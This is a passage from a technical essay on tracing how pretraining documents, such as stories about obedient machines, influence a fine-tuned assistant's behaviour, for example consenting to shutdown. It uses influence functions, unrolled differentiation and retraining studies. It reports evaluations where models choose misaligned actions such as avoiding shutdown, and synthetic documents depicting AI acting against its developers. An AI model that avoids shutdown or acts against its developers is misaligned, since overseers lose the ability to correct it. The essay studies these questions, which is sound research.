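Along any direction where $h$ is zero or positive, $J$ lies between 0 and 1, so fine-tuning can preserve or shrink a document's effect but can't enlarge it. One hypothesis was that the obedience stories made safety training more effective, but the penalty formula allows little mediation of that kind.

The mediated effect need not have the opposite sign to the direct one, because a behaviour can depend on several directions in weight space. Suppose the fine-tuning examples constrain only the sum of two weights, with a curvature of 9.9 in that direction, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A document raises the first weight by 1. Fine-tuning removes nearly all of the excess from the sum by lowering both weights by 0.495. If the behaviour depends only on the second weight, the direct effect is zero and the whole effect is mediated. Fine-tuning has then produced a new effect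 on the behaviour as a side effect of correcting the sum. Under the formula, however, fine-tuning can't move two assistants further apart in weight space than their base models were.

Negative curvature would allow amplification. For example, $J$ is 2 when $\alpha=0.1$ and $h=-0.05$. But most practical methods approximate the Hessian with a Gauss–Newton matrix, whose curvature is never negative for the usual language-model loss. Bao and colleagues do this to make the calculation stable, and it also rules out amplification along any single direction, regardless of the data.

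Both methods also treat the fine-tuning data as fixed. If the stories change the answers that a model writes for its own training, $J$ as defined at the start should include the effect of those answers. The penalty formula omits this effect because $H$ describes only the curvature of the loss on the existing data, not how the data would change. For reinforcement learning, the omitted part could be most of the mediated effect.

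### The share depends on a chosen constant

Suppose a document pushes equally in the three directions in the table, and the behaviour depends equally on each, so that each contributes 1 to the direct effect. The direct effect is 3 for any $\alpha$. For the same document and model, the mediated effect is $-1.91$ if $\alpha$ is 0.01, $-1.49$ if it is 0.1 and $-1.00$ if it is 1.

The direct term is the safer of the two because $g^\top v$ doesn't contain $\alpha$, but it still depends on the damping constant added to the pretraining curvature. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists that constant among the reasons influence functions fail to predict retraining.

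$\alpha$ could perhaps be estimated from the training recipe instead, by treating it as a stand-in for early stopping. Bae and colleagues differentiated through training step by step and found that the constant in an ordinary influence function should be roughly $1/(\eta T)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $T$ is the number of steps. A learning rate of 0.1 for 100 steps gives 0.1. They derived this for the effect of a stage's own training data, so applying it to the base weights is an approximation.

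A developer could also include the penalty in the actual training. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues added one to the fine-tuning of language models and proved that it limits how far the weights can move. They wanted fine-tuning to behave almost linearly, which it doesn't always do without the penalty. A strong penalty can make the model worse at its task. Their algorithm also applies the penalty only to weights whose gradients meet a certain condition, so $J$ would need adjusting. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty already, but it limits changes in the model's outputs rather than the distance between weights.

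Researchers could also test the penalty model on a finished assistant. At the minimum, $\nabla L_{\text{ft}}(\theta_1) = -\alpha u$, so the gradient that remains at the end of fine-tuning should point exactly opposite to the update and be $\alpha$ times as long. If the two vectors point in unrelated directions, no value of $\alpha$ is right.

Bao and colleagues checked the weaker condition that the final weights are close to the base weights. They compared BLOOM-560m with its fine-tuned version, BLOOMZ-560m, and Pythia-2.8b with dolly-v2-3b, an instruction-following model made from it. In both pairs, the distance was at most 8 per cent of the length of the base weights. With $\alpha=10^{-4}$, the penalty would add 0.0184 to BLOOMZ's final loss of 1.6132 and 0.0047 to dolly's loss of 0.8209. They considered these additions negligible.

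We can infer little about $J$ from either figure. If fine-tuning takes a weight from 100 to 105, the weight has moved by 5 per cent, but $J$ is 1 if fine-tuning would add 5 to any starting weight and 0 if it would bring any starting weight to 105. The distance is the same in both cases because it measures the size of one update, whereas $J$ describes how the update would differ for another base model. The small addition to the loss isn't reassuring either. Making $\alpha$ smaller shrinks the addition, but it also pushes $J$ towards zero in every curved direction, which makes the supposed cancellation nearly complete.

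### A missing factor

Bao and colleagues' final formula contains $(H+\alpha I)^{-1}$ where the derivation gives $\alpha(H+\alpha I)^{-1}$. The missing $\alpha$ is harmless for their purpose because it would scale every document's score equally, which does not change the ranking.

Omitting the factor $\alpha$ gives the wrong split between direct and mediated effects. In the example with three directions and $\alpha=0.1$, the true total is 1.51, but the formula without the factor gives 15.1. Subtracting the direct effect of 3 would then give a mediated effect of $+12.1$ instead of $-1.49$, which has the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Restoring the factor requires a specific value of $\alpha$, but Bao and colleagues merge $\alpha$ with the damping constant for the fine-tuning curvature and say only that it is no larger than that constant.

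### EK-FAC

Both $v$ and $J$ require inverting a Hessian that is too large to compute exactly. Bao and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Grosse and colleagues had used for single-stage influence.

EK-FAC ignores curvature between different layers. Within a layer, it uses the fact that the gradient for one token is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at the layer's output. It records how the inputs vary together in one table and how the output gradients vary together in another. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two tables have two million entries in total, while the layer's exact Hessian would have a trillion. EK-FAC combines the tables' eigenvectors into a set of directions in weight space, then measures the curvature along each direction separately, a step called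 the "eigenvalue correction". To apply the inverse to a gradient, it rotates the gradient into these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus the damping constant, and rotates back.

This means the first-order split takes little extra computation. Computing the multi-stage score already produces $g$ and $v$, and their dot product is the direct effect. In the EK-FAC directions for the fine-tuning loss, applying $J$ multiplies each component by $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$.

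Ignoring the curvature between layers may remove much of a mediated effect. $J$ then treats each layer separately, so a document's change to one layer cannot alter what another learns in fine-tuning. If the stories built a feature for obedient machines in an early layer, and safety training then connected that feature to consent in a later one, the calculation would miss the connection. In the formula for frozen layers, the mediated term contains $F_{\Theta W}$, the curvature between the shared layers and the head, so setting that curvature to zero removes the mediated effect entirely. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by computing products with the full Hessian, which was practical for their small models.

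EK-FAC's accuracy is also moderate. Bao and colleagues tested it on a small language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, with about 1.6 million weights included in the analysis. For each of ten test passages, they scored 500 training passages and compared the ranking with the one from conjugate gradients, a slower iterative way of solving for the inverse:

| Method | Rank correlation with conjugate gradients |
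|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.61 |
| EK-FAC, without attention layers | 0.52 |
| LiSSA (another iterative method) | 0.52 |
| Dot product of gradients, no curvature | 0.22 |

EK-FAC took 3.6 seconds per test passage after about 70 minutes of preparation, while conjugate gradients took 15 minutes per passage. The comparison covered a single training stage and used another calculation as its reference, not a retrained model. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three methods, including K-FAC, which EK-FAC refines, and found that top-ranked sentences often lacked the property in question.

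### Removing images and retraining

Chen and colleagues checked their scores against retraining, using small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, they pretrained a network to distinguish birds from frogs and fine-tuned it on 5,000 images from the other eight classes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they pretrained on the digits 0 to 3 and fine-tuned on the other six. They then removed one pretraining image at a time, reran both stages, and compared the change in loss over the whole test set with the predicted change.

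| Data | Shared layers | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | frozen | 0.62 |
| MNIST | frozen | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | updated | 0.40 |
| MNIST, Hessians replaced by identity matrices | frozen | 0.17 |

The drop from 0.47 to 0.17 is good evidence that the curvature matters. The result is weak for updated layers, the case that resembles an assistant, because a correlation of 0.40 means the scores account for about 16 per cent of the variation in the measured changes.

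Each rerun also started from the weights of the original, fully trained models and ran for a limited number of steps, at most 6,000 for pretraining and 3,000 for fine-tuning. This avoids the noise from new initial weights, but it also keeps the new solution near the old one, where a first-order formula works best. The correlations could well be lower for networks trained from scratch.

Removing the 10 per cent of pretraining images scored as most harmful raised accuracy on the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning task from 58.15 to 58.36 per cent, while removing a random 10 per cent lowered it to 58.08. We can't conclude much from differences this small.

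With frozen layers, the average absolute score was 0.055 when fine-tuning repeated the pretraining task and 0.025 when it used two different classes. With updated layers, tripling the number of fine-tuning examples and steps lowered the average from 0.22 to 0.15. Chen and colleagues concluded that pretraining data matter less after more fine-tuning. That is plausible, but they computed these averages from the formula, not by retraining. The scores measure influence on the test loss, and a better-trained model may have a smaller loss gradient $g$, which would lower the scores even if $J$ stayed the same. The result therefore doesn't show that longer fine-tuning cancels more of what the model learned in pretraining.

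### Tracing facts in language models

Bao and colleagues tested whether the multi-stage score could find the sources of facts. They gave the language model BLOOMZ-560m questions such as "Where was X born?" and scored sentences from a collection, knowing which ones stated each fact. They measured how high the first correct sentence ranked and how many correct sentences reached the top ten, over three trials of 200 questions.

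No method was close to perfect, but the multi-stage score did better than keyword search, similarity between the model's internal states, and a single-stage influence function computed on the fine-tuned model alone. It did so only with damping constants of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-8}$. At $10^{-4}$, both influence functions performed about as well as a plain dot product of gradients.

The split depends heavily on which constant in that range is used. Suppose a direction has curvature $10^{-6}$ and the whole damping constant is $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is $10^{-4}$, fine-tuning preserves 99 per cent of a document's push in that direction, and if $\alpha$ is $10^{-8}$, it preserves 1 per cent. A researcher who picked the constant that retrieved facts best would also be deciding, unintentionally, whether the mediated effect was almost zero or cancelled almost all of the direct effect.

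Fact tracing is also an indirect test of influence. Bae and colleagues warn that its connection to the effect of removing data is often unclear, since a sentence can state a fact that the model learned elsewhere. Bao and colleagues confirmed that about 97 per cent of the answers appeared somewhere in the pretraining data, but this doesn't show that the model learned each fact from the sentences they scored.

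Their other example used dolly-v2-3b, which answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest score contradicts this answer. It says that the cookies are not a tradition in China and that people made a very similar cookie in Kyoto in the 19th century. The article's relevance is unsurprising, because the method first selects candidates by text similarity and calculates influence only for those. The same filter would be a problem in a search for mediated effects. A story about a loyal ship's computer might change what a model learns from safety training without resembling the shutdown question, and the filter could discard it before its influence was calculated.

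### Neither test checks the two terms

Both sets of experiments evaluate only the total score. Chen and colleagues add the two terms before comparing the sum with retraining. Their measure, Pearson's correlation, also stays the same when every score is multiplied by a positive constant. If fine-tuning cancelled half of every document's direct effect, the direct term alone would correlate with retraining just as well as the total.

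Bao and colleagues' comparisons leave a similar gap. They tested a gradient dot product, which drops the curvature of both stages, and a single-stage score, which uses only the fine-tuned model. They did not test $g^\top v$, which keeps the pretraining curvature and drops only the fine-tuning part. The multi-stage score's advantage may therefore come entirely from a better estimate of the document's effect on the base model.

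Rankings are poor evidence for the size of either term. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) found that attribution scores remain informative on a range of tasks even when they come from a model not trained on the data. A useful ranking therefore can't establish that $J$ is correct.

One could test the approximation directly by summing $g^\top v$ over a group of documents, scaling the sum for the size of the corpus, and comparing it with the direct effect measured in grafted models. The mediated term needs the same comparison. The group would have to be large enough for its effect to exceed the seed noise, but small enough for the interaction to remain negligible.

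## Following influence through every fine-tuning step

The penalty formula treats the fine-tuned model as if it sat at a minimum near the base weights. But fine-tuning is a sequence of steps, and a document's effect can be traced through each one with calculus, a method called unrolled differentiation.

Let $w_t$ be the weights after $t$ steps of fine-tuning, so that $w_0$ is the base model and $w_T$ is the assistant. Plain gradient descent computes

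$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla L_t(w_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $L_t$ is the loss on the examples in that step. Suppose a document has moved $w_t$ by a small amount $d$. The gradient then changes by $H_t d$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of $L_t$, so the next weights move by $(I-\eta_t H_t)d$. Repeating this for every step gives

$$J = (I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_1H_1)(I-\eta_0H_0).$$

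This formula contains no penalty constant, and fine-tuning doesn't have to reach a minimum. If the curvature in some direction stays at $h$ and the learning rate stays at $\eta$, then $J=(1-\eta h)^T$ in that direction. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 20 steps:

| Curvature $h$ | $J$ from the steps | Mediated effect per unit of direct effect | $J$ from the penalty formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | −0.88 | 0.33 |
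| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2.65 | +1.65 | undefined |

The last column uses $\alpha = 1/(\eta T) = 0.5$, the value that stands in for early stopping. The two formulas give the same result for the flat direction, but in the direction with negative curvature the penalty formula divides by zero.

### How fine-tuning amplifies an effect

Where curvature is negative, the loss surface is shaped like the top of a ridge, and two models that start slightly apart move further apart as they descend. Fine-tuning can therefore amplify a document's effect as well as erase it. Positive curvature can amplify an effect if the learning rate is high enough that $\eta h$ exceeds 2, because each step then overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it started.

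Negative curvature matters for the obedience stories because it can arise when fine-tuning connects a feature to a behaviour. Let $a$ be the strength of a feature for obedient machines and $b$ the strength of its connection to consent. Fine-tuning minimises $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Both weights start at zero, where the gradient is zero, so the model never learns. But if the stories raise the initial $a$ to 0.01, 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 raise $a$ to 0.034 and $b$ to 0.033. The stories have no direct effect on $b$, so its whole increase is mediated.

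The exact Hessian predicts this growth because its curvature is −1 in the direction where both weights rise together. The Gauss–Newton matrix is zero at the starting point, so a method that relies on it would give $J=I$ and no mediated effect. EK-FAC misses the same kind of effect by omitting the curvature between layers.

Computing the split doesn't require writing out $J$, which has as many entries as the full Hessian. A researcher can start with the gradient of the behaviour, $\lambda_T=g$, and work backwards through the run:

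$$\lambda_t = (I-\eta_tH_t)\lambda_{t+1}.$$

The last vector, $\lambda_0$, equals $J^\top g$. For any document that moves the base weights by $v$, the direct effect is $g^\top v$ and the mediated effect is $(\lambda_0-g)^\top v$, so one backward pass is enough to separate the two effects for one behaviour and any number of documents. A forward pass, which applies the same steps to $v$ in their original order, separates them for one group of documents and any number of behaviours.

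### SOURCE

The backward pass needs the weights from every step. When Bae and colleagues wrote in 2024, the largest model they knew of that anyone had unrolled exactly had 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, uses a handful of saved checkpoints instead. It divides training into segments, and within each segment it treats the average gradient, curvature and learning rate as constant. It also treats random variation at different steps as independent. A segment with $K$ steps, average learning rate $\bar\eta$ and average curvature $\bar H$ then contributes

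$$(I-\bar\eta\bar H)^K \approx \exp(-\bar\eta K\bar H).$$

For the three directions in the table, the exponential gives 0.14, 1 and 2.72, close to the exact values.

SOURCE also replaces the inverse Hessian in $v$. In a direction with curvature $h$, the ordinary influence function multiplies a document's gradient by $1/h$, which grows without bound as $h$ approaches 0. SOURCE multiplies it by $(1-e^{-\bar\eta Kh})/h$, which approaches $\bar\eta K$ instead. If a segment has 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the multiplier can't exceed 10. The early-stopping value in the table, $1/(\eta T)$, comes from this limit.

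The practical version can't detect amplification, because it relies on EK-FAC and so never finds negative curvature.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on image classifiers trained in two stages. One dataset, RotatedMNIST, contains handwritten digits at five angles from 0 to 60 degrees. They trained a network on four angles, continued training on the fifth, and asked how the first-stage images affected predictions for the fifth. The other dataset, PACS, contains pictures in different styles. To check SOURCE's scores, they drew 100 random subsets of half the data and retrained on each subset at least five times.

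SOURCE ranked the subsets more accurately than the other methods on both datasets. The comparison somewhat favoured SOURCE because the ordinary influence functions had to treat the two datasets as one. The experiments tested only total effects. An older method, HYDRA, sets the curvature to zero at every step, which makes $J=I$ and would leave only the direct effect of first-stage data. Bae and colleagues found that accurate curvature improved predictions, but they compared SOURCE with HYDRA only on FashionMNIST, where training had one stage. A two-stage comparison would have tested whether the mediated term helps.

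### Exact differentiation with MAGIC

MAGIC calculates the derivative of the actual training run without averaging the curvature. It works backwards as described above and reconstructs the weights at each step from a small number of saved states. For a run of $T$ steps, this takes about $T+T\log T$ training steps in total. According to *MAGIC*, the calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and a researcher has to repeat it for each behaviour.

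The method's predictions are much more accurate than those of earlier methods. When the researchers removed a random 1 per cent of the training data from an image classifier, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best alternatives. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while the alternatives did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, up to 20 per cent, because the method is a first-order approximation.

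The data removed in the Gemma-2B test were instruction-tuning examples, so the test did not measure the influence of pretraining data. MAGIC also requires a "smooth" training process, in which small changes to the data cause only small changes to the derivative. A simple way to achieve this is to train the model for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps.

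*MathaMAGICal* tried to differentiate through all 30,518 pretraining steps of a model with 86 million parameters. The gradient grew by about 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each backward step. Even at the lower rate, it would grow by a factor of about $10^{53}$ over the run, but single-precision arithmetic can't represent numbers much above $10^{38}$. As a result, 45 per cent of the scores were not finite. Limiting the size of the gradient prevented the overflow, but the scores then had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 with retraining, which could easily have arisen by chance.

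The scores were much more accurate over short stretches of training. In the 152-million-parameter model, scores for four 100-step windows had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with retraining. In one test on the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when the window was extended to 400 steps. That test also used smaller batches, so it's unclear how much of the failure came from the number of steps.

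They also trained models in two stages, first on either ordinary web text or code, then on arithmetic. Before the second stage, neither model could solve any of 200 test problems. After 800 steps of arithmetic, the model that started with web text solved 26 and the one that started with code solved 130. MAGIC's scores for short windows of the arithmetic stage were almost perfect (correlations above 0.99), but they ranked only arithmetic examples. The scores couldn't show which code documents had prepared the model to learn arithmetic, or separate what the code had left in the weights from how it changed the arithmetic updates.

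Someone investigating the shutdown answer could avoid differentiating all of pretraining by stopping the backward pass at the base weights, then using an ordinary influence function to estimate $v$ for each pretraining document. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, notes that unrolling needs intermediate checkpoints. The developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only final weights, so researchers can unroll only the fine-tuning they do themselves. That is enough for the fine-tuning half of this calculation, but estimating $v$ would still require pretraining data. As of late 2026, no study appears to have used SOURCE or MAGIC to trace a fine-tuned language model's behaviour to its pretraining documents.

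Running one backward pass per behaviour is also manageable here, because a researcher could average the log-odds of consent over hundreds of shutdown prompts and differentiate the average once. For questions about many separate behaviours, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by using each backward pass to measure a weighted combination of behaviours, then using forward passes to estimate the scores for each one. The largest language model in the paper had 92 million parameters.

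### Errors in the scores

Assistants are usually trained with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to set the size of each step. A change in one gradient therefore affects later steps through the averages as well as the weights, so an exact calculation has to track both.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters. They removed one example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run, and compared the change in loss with the predictions of two formulas. One assumed plain gradient descent and the other followed AdamW. These are the rank correlations for two language models:

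| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the wrong optimiser was a large source of error, and correcting it roughly doubled most of these correlations. Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. In small image networks, this error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run.

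Pretraining documents are much harder to score than examples from the last few steps of fine-tuning, because their effects have to pass through every step. The SOURCE and MAGIC results may therefore be better than one would get for an assistant fine-tuned for thousands of steps.

Deng and colleagues' correlations for Llama are well below MAGIC's 0.97 for Gemma, but the tests were very different. MAGIC predicted the effect of removing 1 per cent of the data from the whole run, while Deng and colleagues removed one example from one step. They did not test MAGIC, reinforcement learning or models larger than Llama 3.2-1B. They also estimated the error for each example without retraining, and in small image networks these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. A similar check might identify documents whose scores are too unreliable to use.

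Scores can also fail to find the right documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. SOURCE recovered less than 35 per cent of those documents in every test, while keyword search did well throughout. Part of the problem was that the gradient of the usual loss almost disappears for a word the model predicts confidently. Scores computed from a checkpoint saved after the model learned a fact may therefore give little weight to the words that taught it.

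Using log-odds instead, and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document, increased the share recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. This helps with finding documents, but it doesn't necessarily help with measuring direct and mediated effects, because the new scores are no longer derivatives of the training that took place.

### When influence changes sign

A document can help a model at one point in training and harm it at another. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) showed this in a small network that learned the properties of animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, and during that stage training on a dog helped it learn about a sparrow. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made its predictions about the sparrow worse.

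Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern by retraining without the dog and comparing the two networks throughout training. They also removed examples for only a short period, and the effect was largest when that period matched the predicted peak in influence.

Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, showed similar changes. Learning opening brackets and quotation marks initially helped the models learn closing ones, and vice versa, but this effect soon reversed. The influence between words in repeated patterns began to rise after about 128 steps, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. This timing matched earlier findings about when the models develop the circuit that continues such patterns. The Pythia results are estimates of influence and were not tested by retraining, but in a smaller language model, giving repeated patterns extra weight as the circuit began to form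 sped up the circuit's development more than doing so earlier.

These changes can make $v$ inaccurate, because its calculation uses only the final base weights. If a story mattered mainly midway through pretraining, when the model was first forming a concept of an obedient machine, using the final checkpoint could give the story's influence the wrong size or even the wrong sign. Placing the stories in midtraining would reduce this error, because the base checkpoint would be closer to the point where the model learned from them.

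Lee and colleagues also warn that adding up influence over a whole run can hide opposite effects at different stages. The sum may still be correct as a total, but it says little about how the total arose. The same can happen to a mediated effect. Let $J_s$ describe supervised fine-tuning and $J_r$ the reinforcement learning that follows, so that $J=J_rJ_s$. With $M_s=J_s-I$ and $M_r=J_r-I$,

$$J = I + M_s + M_r + M_rM_s.$$

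These terms are, respectively, the effects through the base weights, the supervised update, the reinforcement-learning update, and both updates in turn. To first order, the four effects add up exactly, so there is no need to choose among the 24 possible sequences for switching them on.

Suppose supervised fine-tuning halves an effect and reinforcement learning doubles it. The four terms are $1$, $-0.5$, $1$ and $-0.5$. They sum to $1$, which equals the direct effect, so the mediated effect is zero even though both stages changed the document's influence. Reporting all four terms would reveal these changes.

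### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the weights affect each update through the sampled responses as well as through the loss. Let $\pi_w(y)$ be the probability of response $y$, and let $A(y)$ be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. Let $s_w(y)=\nabla\log\pi_w(y)$ be the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more likely. In a simple version of the algorithm, the average update is the learning rate times

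$$G(w)=\sum_y \pi_w(y)\,A(y)\,s_w(y).$$

Differentiating with respect to the weights gives two terms:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial w} = \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_w(y)A(y)\nabla^2\log\pi_w(y)}_{\text{through the loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_w(y)A(y)\,s_w(y)s_w(y)^\top}_{\text{through the sampled responses}}.$$

The average reward also depends on the weights, but this doesn't change the expected update, because the $s_w(y)$ average to zero. For one step, $J$ is the identity plus the learning rate times the sum of the two terms.

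In a simple example, a model's only weight is its log-odds of consenting to shutdown. It consents 10 per cent of the time and receives a reward of 1 for consenting and 0 for refusing, so the advantages are 0.9 and −0.1. The first term, which holds the sampled responses fixed, is exactly zero, and the second, which accounts for the change in sampling, is 0.072. With a learning rate of 1, a document that slightly raises the initial log-odds will have a 7.2 per cent larger effect on the log-odds after the step, because the model samples consent more often and training therefore reinforces it more often.

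If a researcher records the responses and holds them fixed, the second term disappears. The calculation then gives $J=1$ and no mediated effect, even though all the amplification comes from sampling. At a consent rate of 90 per cent, the second term is −0.072, so reinforcement learning shrinks the document's effect instead, and holding the responses fixed would hide this too.

The two terms are first-order approximations of the effects measured in the earlier experiment, where one base model supplied the initial weights and another generated the data. For a single step, the effect through the initial weights is $I$ plus the loss term, and the effect through the generated data is the sampling term. Running that experiment would be a good way to check the calculation.

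MAGIC can't simply be extended to the second term. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every sampled word the same but occasionally changes one, so the response doesn't change smoothly. A researcher would instead have to estimate the average from the advantages and gradients of many responses. These estimates would be noisy, and multiplying them across hundreds of steps would compound the noise.

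Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, complicates this further. It uses a critic, which predicts rewards, as well as the usual reference model. The critic and reference model usually start from the same weights as the model being trained, so the obedience stories could also influence every update through them, and a complete $J$ would need extra terms.

Existing attribution methods for PPO address a narrower problem. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score each response by comparing its gradient with the gradient on a set of good worked answers. They discard responses that push the weights in the opposite direction and count the rest more heavily. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised one model's exact-match accuracy from 40 to 46 per cent.

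The score uses only the current weights, so it leaves out a response's effect on later training. It also doesn't account for how the model came to produce the responses. It can help choose which responses to train on, but it can't connect them to pretraining documents. Recording gradients is less of an obstacle, since Liu and colleagues' library can capture them during pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

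Even tracing a behaviour to the responses that produced it is difficult. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model during reinforcement learning. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without using information about the behaviour, found the relevant steps 4.2 to 4.5 times as often as chance. This matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs. Scores for individual responses also changed between seeds and when Nautiyal generated new responses. A study that tries to follow pretraining documents through reinforcement learning should include the same gradient-size comparison, because documents that cause large updates could otherwise appear to explain almost any behaviour.

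## How much of a pretraining effect survives fine-tuning

Retraining avoids the approximations in these formulas. Researchers can pretrain models on different corpora and fine-tune them all in the same way. The difference between the fine-tuned models' results is the total effect of changing the corpus. If the researchers also test the base models, they can divide the effect after fine-tuning by the effect before it and call the result the share that survived.

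In several of the experiments below, fine-tuning had effects other than weakening what the base model learned. This makes the share of a pretraining effect that survives fine-tuning harder to interpret.

### Documents about aligned and misaligned AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on four corpora. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. One corpus was unfiltered. In another, the researchers replaced most of the text about AI, which they identified with a keyword list that flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two combined the unfiltered text with synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. In one set of documents the AI systems act as their developers would want (aligned),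 and in the other they act against those wishes (misaligned).

The test had 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown. Tice and colleagues based the documents on 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would generalise.

All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on about 270,000 comparisons, including some safety examples. The models didn't generate any of this data, so the documents could affect the final answers only through the base weights and the fine-tuning update.

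The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. The last two columns are for fine-tuned models with different system prompts (instructions that come before the question), one describing the model as "an AI assistant" and the other as "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" (HHH). In the "late" rows, the synthetic documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining.

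| Corpus | Base model | Fine-tuned, plain prompt | Fine-tuned, HHH prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| AI text removed | 30.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Aligned documents late | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned documents late | 73.5 | 47.5 | 42.6 |

Adding aligned documents throughout training cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent in the base model. After fine-tuning, with the HHH prompt, the rates were 34 per cent without those documents and 9 per cent with them. The effect generalised to the separate questions, where the rates were 40 and 6 per cent before fine-tuning and 31 and 7 per cent after.

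With the plain prompt, which is closer to the prompt used for the base models, 81 per cent of the effect remained (28.6 of 35.5 percentage points). For the late aligned documents, 61 per cent of the effect remained when measured in percentage points, but only about 32 per cent when measured in log-odds, because a fall from 45 to 1 per cent is a very large change in log-odds.

Testing the base models would also have given the wrong ranking. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on aligned documents late in pretraining made a tenth as many misaligned choices as the one trained on them throughout. After fine-tuning, it made slightly more than the other model with the plain prompt.

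Fine-tuning made both of these models worse under that prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute changes like this to the safety examples, which were mostly about dangerous or toxic user requests, whereas the synthetic documents were about deception and power-seeking by AI systems.

Stories were much less effective than these documents. In a separate comparison, the researchers added fiction about good AI characters during midtraining, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. They suggest this is because many of the tokens in fiction describe plot and scenery, and because their main documents closely resembled the test questions. Stories about obedient machines might therefore affect answers about shutdown much less than one would expect from the table.

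### The misaligned documents had the opposite effect after fine-tuning

Including the misaligned documents throughout training raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent. After fine-tuning, however, this model's rate was lower than the unfiltered model's, by 14 percentage points with the plain prompt and 13 with the HHH prompt.

Simple carry-over can't explain this reversal. If fine-tuning only preserved or weakened a learned tendency, it could shrink a harmful effect to zero but could not make it beneficial. The results on the separate questions are even harder to explain that way. Both base models had rates of about 40 per cent on those questions, so there was almost no difference to carry over. After fine-tuning, the rates with the plain prompt were 39 per cent for the unfiltered model and 19 per cent for the model trained with misaligned documents.

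The same fine-tuning recipe changed the two models' behaviour by different amounts, but it may still have changed their weights in the same way. Suppose the documents raise the log-odds of a misaligned choice by 0.25 and also teach the model to recognise misaligned actions. Suppose also that fine-tuning makes the same update to both models, one that lowers the log-odds by 0.9 whenever the model recognises such an action. Only the model trained on the documents recognises them, so the documents' final effect is $0.25-0.9=-0.65$. Because the updates are identical, the whole effect is direct under the weight-based split, even though its sign has changed.

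Alternatively, being able to recognise misaligned actions could help the model learn more from the safety examples. The fine-tuning updates would then differ, and at least part of the effect could be mediated. Tice and colleagues suggest something close to this, citing earlier work in which exposure to undesirable behaviour early in training made that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because it doesn't include a model that combines one base model with the other's fine-tuning update.

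It does give a rough version of the output-based split, which needs only the four ordinary models. With the plain prompt, the average rates imply a direct effect of about $+0.25$ in log-odds and a mediated effect of about $-0.89$, for a total of $-0.64$. These figures are approximate because the formula applies to individual prompts, not to averages across them, and because the base and fine-tuned models had slightly different prompts.

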